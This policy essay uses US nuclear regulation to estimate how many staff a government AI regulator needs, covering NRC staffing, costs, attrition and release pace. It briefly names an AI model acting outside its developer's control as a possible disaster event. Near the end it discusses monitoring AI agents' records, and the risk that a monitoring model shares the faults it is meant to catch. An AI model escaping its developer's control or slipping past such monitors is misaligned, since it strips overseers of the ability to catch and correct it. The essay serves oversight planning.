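Supervisors can limit the risk by examining sensitive models on the company's own computers and taking away only their conclusions. They would rarely need the details of the company's training algorithms, which are among its most valuable secrets. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest deciding in advance which findings to publish, which to share only with the company and which to classify.

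Some remedies for regulatory capture make it harder to protect developers' secrets. A supervisor who rotates between developers eventually learns several companies' secrets, while one who stays with a single developer can reveal only that company's. Horizontal examinations, which review several companies at once, create the same risk sooner. A regulator could let supervisors compare safety practices without telling them how each company trains its models, but the two subjects will sometimes be hard to separate.

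### Cost and scope

A supervisory team the size of a bank's would not cost much by the standards of AI companies. At the $350,000 per employee that IFP assumes for CAISI, 15 to 20 people would cost about $5.3 million to $7.0 million a year. An American nuclear operator pays $5.9 million in annual fees for one reactor. Even at the $1 million a year that Thomas considers the going rate for a good AI engineer, the team's pay would total $15 million to $20 million. He would raise the money through a charge on companies that provide computing power, so that no single developer could use its contribution as leverage.

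The time required of the companies' staff is harder to estimate. Each request for information takes time to answer, and Wills acknowledges that flexible rules can leave a company unsure how to comply. He also worries that a supervisor's duties could gradually spread from catastrophic risks to other concerns about AI, which would add to the burden and distract the team. A law could prevent some of this by assigning privacy, discrimination and similar subjects to other regulators.

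The expense would grow if AI became cheaper to develop and many more companies reached the frontier. Fifty developers with 15 supervisors each would need 750 people, and that many people with the right skills would be difficult to find. Bank regulators avoid this problem by supervising only a few very large institutions most intensively. An AI regulator could likewise assign full teams only to the companies with the most capable models and examine the rest less often.

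## Whether the NRC's ratio shows how much AI oversight is enough

Copying the NRC's pattern for five AI developers would take roughly 190 to 380 people, including fixed staff. Whether a government should aim for a number like that depends on an argument with four premises:

1. The NRC has about the right number of staff for the reactors it oversees.
2. The need for oversight grows with the number of facilities.
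3. One AI developer needs at least as much attention as one reactor.
4. A government can hire the staff, and they can do the work.

If all four premises are true, an AI regulator with fewer staff per developer than the NRC has per reactor is too small. Each premise has a serious weakness, but some of the weaknesses are reasons for a larger regulator.

### The case that nuclear power is over-regulated

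People who think the NRC is too strict mostly object to its rules. Nuclear regulation relies on safety margins and "defence in depth", which means using several barriers so that one failure does not release radiation. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power's new rule book* (2026) points out that both add caution by design, and that many of the resulting requirements cost more than they are worth. Extra margins may make sense if a commission's only goal is safety, but the NRC must now also consider efficiency.

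Radiation exposure is a much-disputed example. Since 1972, first the Atomic Energy Commission and then the NRC have required plants to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limit. The requirement relies on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose can do harm. As Longstreth and colleagues recount, the NRC acknowledged in 2021 that it is generally impossible to tell whether very low doses cause additional disease. The Breakthrough Institute's *Estimation of Cost Reductions From Risk Informed Radiation Standards* argues that the current standards impose undue costs on nuclear plants. In July 2026 the NRC proposed keeping the model but replacing the open-ended requirement with a graded one. Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety engineers who oppose loosening the standards, object that nobody has a well-tested alternative.

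In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) tried to measure how much regulation adds to the cost of building a plant. They studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around a reactor, whose direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 percent of the increase to safety checks that interrupted construction and another 30 percent to research and design changes. The remaining 40 percent or so came from other declines in workers' productivity, such as time lost waiting for tools and materials. Some of the design changes also had safety purposes, so regulation's true share may be higher. But the building's direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total cost, so the result may not hold for the rest of the plant.

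The American Action Forum, a think tank, estimated in 2017 that regulation cost the average operating plant $60 million a year. It also found that operating costs had risen almost exactly in step with the number of NRC restrictions. This is weak evidence that the restrictions raised costs, because any two figures that rise over the same years will be correlated.

Even if the $60 million figure is only roughly right, most of it pays for complying with rules, since the NRC's annual fees for a plant with the average 1.7 reactors come to about $10 million in 2026. The NRC could therefore halve its staff and leave most of the burden in place, or add to it by making companies wait longer for decisions. The case against over-regulation is mainly about what the NRC requires rather than how many people it should employ.

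### The case that the NRC is too weak

Other critics think the NRC does too little. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a 1996 report by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, found that the NRC had not yet verified 389 high-priority safety improvements that companies said they had made. Another 76 improvements were unfinished, at no fewer than 62 plants. Since 1984 the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues without requiring any change. The group blamed the agency's cosy relationship with the industry.

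The unverified improvements are the best evidence that the NRC had too few staff, because checking finished work takes inspectors' time. There were about 3.5 for each of the 110 reactors then operating. The 33 closed issues are harder to interpret, since the NRC may have investigated a problem and correctly decided that it did not justify a new rule. The Project on Government Oversight also cited a finding by Congress's auditors that companies, not the NRC, had discovered all 16 significant events reported for 1993. This is roughly what one would expect when a plant has hundreds of employees and only a few inspectors.

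The present agency faces similar complaints. According to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), the NRC had implemented none of the nine priority recommendations GAO identified in May 2025. They covered subjects such as the security of radioactive sources and the licensing of advanced reactors. A staff shortage could explain the delay, but so could the reorganisation or disagreement about what is urgent.

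### Why the safety record doesn't settle the dispute

No American power reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island, which might suggest that the NRC's staffing has been adequate. But serious accidents are so rare that their absence is weak evidence. American reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since 1979. When an event has not happened in a given number of years, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible yearly rate at three divided by that number:

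3 ÷ 4,500 ≈ 1 in 1,500

The NRC has long used 1 in 10,000 a year as a benchmark for the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core. We can't determine from the record alone whether the average reactor meets that benchmark or is several times more dangerous.

The effect of a change in staffing would be even harder to see. Suppose that cutting staff doubled the risk of an accident from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Over 20 years, the expected number of accidents at 95 reactors would rise from 0.19 to 0.38. The chance of having no accident would fall only from 83 percent to 68 percent, so 20 years without an accident would still be the most likely outcome.

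Minor events are common enough to study. Companies must report to the NRC when, for example, a safety system fails or a reactor shuts down unexpectedly. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, counted these reports and found that the typical reactor filed 97 percent fewer in 2020 than it had in 1984. Nearly all the drop came before 2001. Since then the average has stayed at about one report per reactor every three months.

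The NRC's staffing did not follow the same pattern. The staffing in its enacted budget rose from 3,061 full-time equivalents in 2005 to 3,931 in 2011, then fell to about 3,190 by 2018, while the rate of reports hardly changed. If staff numbers strongly affected plant safety, those years should show some sign of it. This test is rough, because many of the additional staff were reviewing new reactors and had little to do with existing ones. Companies also had their own reasons to improve, since a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing.

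Benson found some evidence that scrutiny helps. Reactors that had waited longer for their operating licences later reported fewer events, even after he allowed for their age, their technical features and the politics of their states. A review that took 1 percent longer was associated with about 0.4 percent fewer reports. He cautions that the data can't show that longer reviews caused the difference. A long review also doesn't necessarily mean a large staff, because it may take a long time either when engineers examine the plant closely or when there are too few of them.

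The NRC has had between about 26 and 44 staff per reactor since 1980, and the safety record does not show which number in that range is best. An AI regulator that copied the current ratio would be adopting a number set by past budgets.

### Slow-changing reactors and fast-changing AI

The NRC's inspection work grows fairly steadily with the number of reactors because the reactors are similar and change slowly. All 95 use ordinary water as a coolant, and inspectors can follow the same procedures at every plant. When a valve fails at one plant, the NRC knows which others to check.

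The agency has had more difficulty with designs that were still changing. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had licences that covered both construction and operation. The builders needed 180 small design changes during construction, and Longstreth and colleagues report that each one had to go through the NRC's amendment process. That is 90 changes per reactor, about as many as the NRC now expects from an operating reactor in 15 years.

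AI developers release new models every few months and often alter them in between. For this kind of work, the number of staff depends on how often each company changes something:

staff = developers × reviews per developer each year × staff-years per review

If ten people spend three months reviewing a model, the review takes 2.5 staff-years. Five developers that each release four models a year would need 50 reviewers. If each released one a month, they would need 150. Applying the NRC's ratio to the number of companies would give the same staffing level in both cases, because there would still be five.

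The pace of AI releases also limits how thorough a review can be. The NRC took 18 months to complete its technical review of TerraPower's application for a construction permit, which was fast by its standards. An AI developer would probably replace a model several times in that period. A regulator could instead examine the developer's methods continuously and spend less time on each release.

Some of the work might become easier with repetition, because a new model often resembles the one before it and a regulator can run the same automated tests on both. But the number of developers would still be a poor guide to the workload. If two companies merged and kept releasing as many models as before, a regulator that set its staff by the number of companies would lose staff even though it had just as much work.

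### Comparing the hazards

Engineers can at least estimate how dangerous a reactor is. Guerra and Khlaaf trace the method to the NRC's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*. The study covered the chance that an accident would damage the core, the chance that radiation would then escape from the building, and the resulting illness and death. The first, called core damage frequency, is now a standard measure that lets regulators compare plants.

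The early estimates had large gaps. The 1975 study overlooked accident causes such as earthquakes and ageing equipment, and the NRC later withdrew its approval of the study's summary, which had presented reactor accidents as less likely than fires or plane crashes. But the study was still useful to the NRC despite its flaws. According to Longstreth and colleagues, later analysis found that it had correctly identified the type of risk that led to the Three Mile Island accident.

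AI has no equivalent measure, and researchers don't agree on which event should correspond to a damaged core. Candidates include a model acting outside its developer's control and the theft of a dangerous model's weights. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often either would happen or how much harm would follow.

This makes it impossible to show that one developer needs at least as much attention as one reactor. The best argument that it does is that copies of a single model run in many places at once, so one fault could do damage around the world, and a developer has nothing as solid as a containment building to limit it. But no AI accident has yet done harm on the scale of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and many AI models could do little damage even if they failed, whereas every operating reactor contains enough radioactive material to be dangerous.

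A measure of the hazard would still not be enough to set the number of staff, because what matters is how much each additional inspector reduces the risk. Suppose that a severe reactor accident would cost $100 billion and that an inspector costs $350,000 a year. The inspector is worth hiring if he or she lowers the yearly chance of an accident by at least:

$350,000 ÷ $100 billion = 3.5 in a million

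For a reactor with a risk of 1 in 10,000, that is a 3.5 percent reduction. No one knows whether one more inspector would reduce the risk that much. The NRC posts at least two resident inspectors at every site, whatever the plant's estimated risk, rather than setting its staffing this way. For an AI developer, the cost and likelihood of a disaster are also unknown.

How much AI oversight is enough also depends on people's values. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found risk analysis in the 1960s, thought the amount of risk a society should accept depended partly on public attitudes. Two people could agree on the chance of an AI disaster and still want regulators of very different sizes.

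### Pay and experience

The NRC has trouble keeping experienced staff, even though nuclear engineers earn much less than AI researchers. In its 2027 budget justification, the agency says it often recruits well at entry level and spends heavily on training, but finds it harder to keep people as they become more valuable to other employers. Private companies offer higher pay, faster raises and bonuses, and the difference grows with experience. The agency says it can't match them "dollar-for-dollar". Its most critical needs include resident inspectors and senior risk engineers.

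| Fiscal year | Retired | Resigned | All departures | Joined | Attrition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 119 | 23 | 189 | 107 | 6.8% |
| 2022 | 157 | 47 | 253 | 209 | 9.4% |
| 2024 | 124 | 30 | 211 | 279 | 7.6% |
| 2025 | 179 | 127 | 335 | 105 | 12.4% |
| 2026, as projected in December 2025 | 180 | 120 | 346 | 186 | 12.0% |

Pay can't be the only reason, because the gap with industry already existed in 2024, when only 30 people resigned, compared with 127 in 2025. The NRC mainly attributes the rise in departures to a government programme that let employees resign or retire at a later date. But by its own figures, only 23 people left under that programme in 2025, when total departures rose by 124. President Trump's order to reorganise the agency and cut jobs may have persuaded others to leave. By the end of June 2026, more people had left than the NRC had expected to lose all year.

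Staff totals understate the loss of experience, because an engineer with 25 years' experience and a new graduate each count as one FTE. Greenwald (2026), who heads a group that campaigns for new nuclear power, noted that many of those who left in 2025 had worked at the agency for over a decade. She worried that they had not passed on enough of what they knew. Commissioner Crowell told senators in May 2026 that "interns and fellows" would replace the most experienced people, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* (2026). FEDweek described a similar warning that new employees may be unable to do the job without extensive help from experienced colleagues.

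An AI regulator would face a much larger pay gap. The standard federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000, although agencies can get exceptions for some posts. Thomas considers $1 million a year the going rate for specialists. Paying 40 of them that much would cost $40 million a year, more than NIST's whole 2027 request for CAISI. A private body funded by the industry could pay more than a federal agency, which is one of the better arguments for Thomas's plan.

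Governments have still hired some very capable people, including the 100 or more technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute. Some researchers will accept lower pay to do work they consider important, and a regulator also needs lawyers, investigators and security experts, who don't earn $1 million. So it seems realistic for a government to hire about 100 specialists. No government has tried to hire several hundred, and keeping them may be harder than finding them. At the NRC's recent attrition rate of 12 percent, a body of 300 would need to replace 36 people a year.

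### Counting staff when AI does some of the work

A staff ratio assumes that one person does about the same amount of work from year to year, which is doubtful even at the NRC. Longstreth and colleagues cite an engineer at Southern Company, which owns Southern Nuclear, who reported that recent changes had led to a 45 percent cut in the effort needed to review applications to raise reactors' power. The NRC and the companies had agreed on better ways to prepare applications and had bundled related parts to avoid repeating analysis. If that figure is right, 55 people can now do reviews that used to take 100.

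AI could change the figures further. The *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, by the NRC's chief AI officer, Flanders, lists uses that the agency has begun or is developing, such as helping to review licence renewals and power increases, preparing for inspections, drafting documents and summarising meetings. The plan describes most of this work as early-stage. The NRC was still running pilots, had no dedicated research funding for AI and had not yet chosen how to measure success, so there is no evidence yet of how many staff these tools can replace. The NRC's inspector general lists the impact of AI among the agency's main management challenges.

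Guerra and Khlaaf think language models are unsuitable for licensing, whether companies or regulators use them. They argue that preparing and reviewing a safety case is meant to make people understand why a plant is safe, and that a model-written document can look complete even if nobody has gained that understanding. They add that a tiny mistake in a nuclear licence could be catastrophic. Their objection is strongest for judgements about safety and weaker for searching old records or summarising a meeting, where a person can easily check the result.

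Developers are also giving more of their work to AI, so an AI regulator could become far more productive and still fall behind. In the earlier example, 20 supervisors could read 6,800 of the 840,000 records that a company's 5,000 AI agents produced each week, or 0.8 percent. Suppose that AI tools then let each supervisor check ten times as many records, while the company increased its agents to 100,000:

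68,000 ÷ 16,800,000 ≈ 0.4 percent

The supervisors would be doing ten times as much work and checking half as large a share, but the ratio of staff to developers would not change.

Using AI to supervise AI can also make a regulator less independent. The NRC protects its independence by maintaining its own computer codes. A regulator that used a developer's model to examine that developer's records would lose some of this protection, because the model might have the same faults the supervisors were looking for. The regulator could instead use a competing developer's model or one it ran itself, and plant known errors in the records to see how many the model missed. This would require computing power and engineers, which a budget should list alongside the number of staff.

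### Uses that survive

The NRC's ratio can still give a rough idea of scale. Like a nuclear regulator, an AI regulator would need a core staff however few developers it oversaw, so a dozen inspectors would not be enough for five developers. The ratio is weaker evidence for an upper limit, because AI changes faster than reactors do and nobody knows how great the hazard is. A few hundred people is a sensible starting point for planning, which the regulator can revise once it has some experience.

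The list of jobs the NRC does is more useful than the number of people who do them. Anyone designing an AI regulator can go through the list and ask who would do each job.

| Job at the NRC | Possible counterpart for AI developers |
|---|---|
| Rule writing | Setting standards for testing, security and the internal use of models |
| Licensing | Deciding whether a company may train, use or release a model |
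| Inspection | Examining records and safeguards directly at the company |
| Research | Developing independent tests and better measures of risk |
| Study of events | Collecting reports of incidents and warning other developers |
| Emergency response | Keeping trained people on call in case a model causes harm or someone steals it |
| Enforcement | Investigating violations and imposing penalties |
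| Training | Teaching new examiners and keeping experienced ones up to date |

CAISI does only a few of these jobs. Outside evaluators could do some of the testing and inspection. Studying events is easy to neglect because no single company is responsible for it, and the NRC had no office for it until after Three Mile Island.

That accident is also a reason to hire staff early. The NRC had to recruit inspectors and specialists when it urgently needed them, and two years later it still had over 200 vacancies. Meanwhile it was issuing new requirements for plants already under construction. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that nuclear construction crews installed far less steel and concrete per hour in 1980 than in 1979. According to a government database they cite, costs rose in those years partly because designs kept changing to meet new rules. Longstreth and colleagues think some of the NRC's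 older rules deserve another look because the agency adopted them when it understood the risks less well or was trying to calm public distrust.

An AI regulator that hired most of its staff after a disaster would write rules under the same pressure, with new staff. Hiring early can also be a mistake, as the NRC found when companies never built most of the reactors it had expanded to review. The safest first hires are researchers, rule writers and a few experienced examiners, because the regulator will need them however many developers it oversees.
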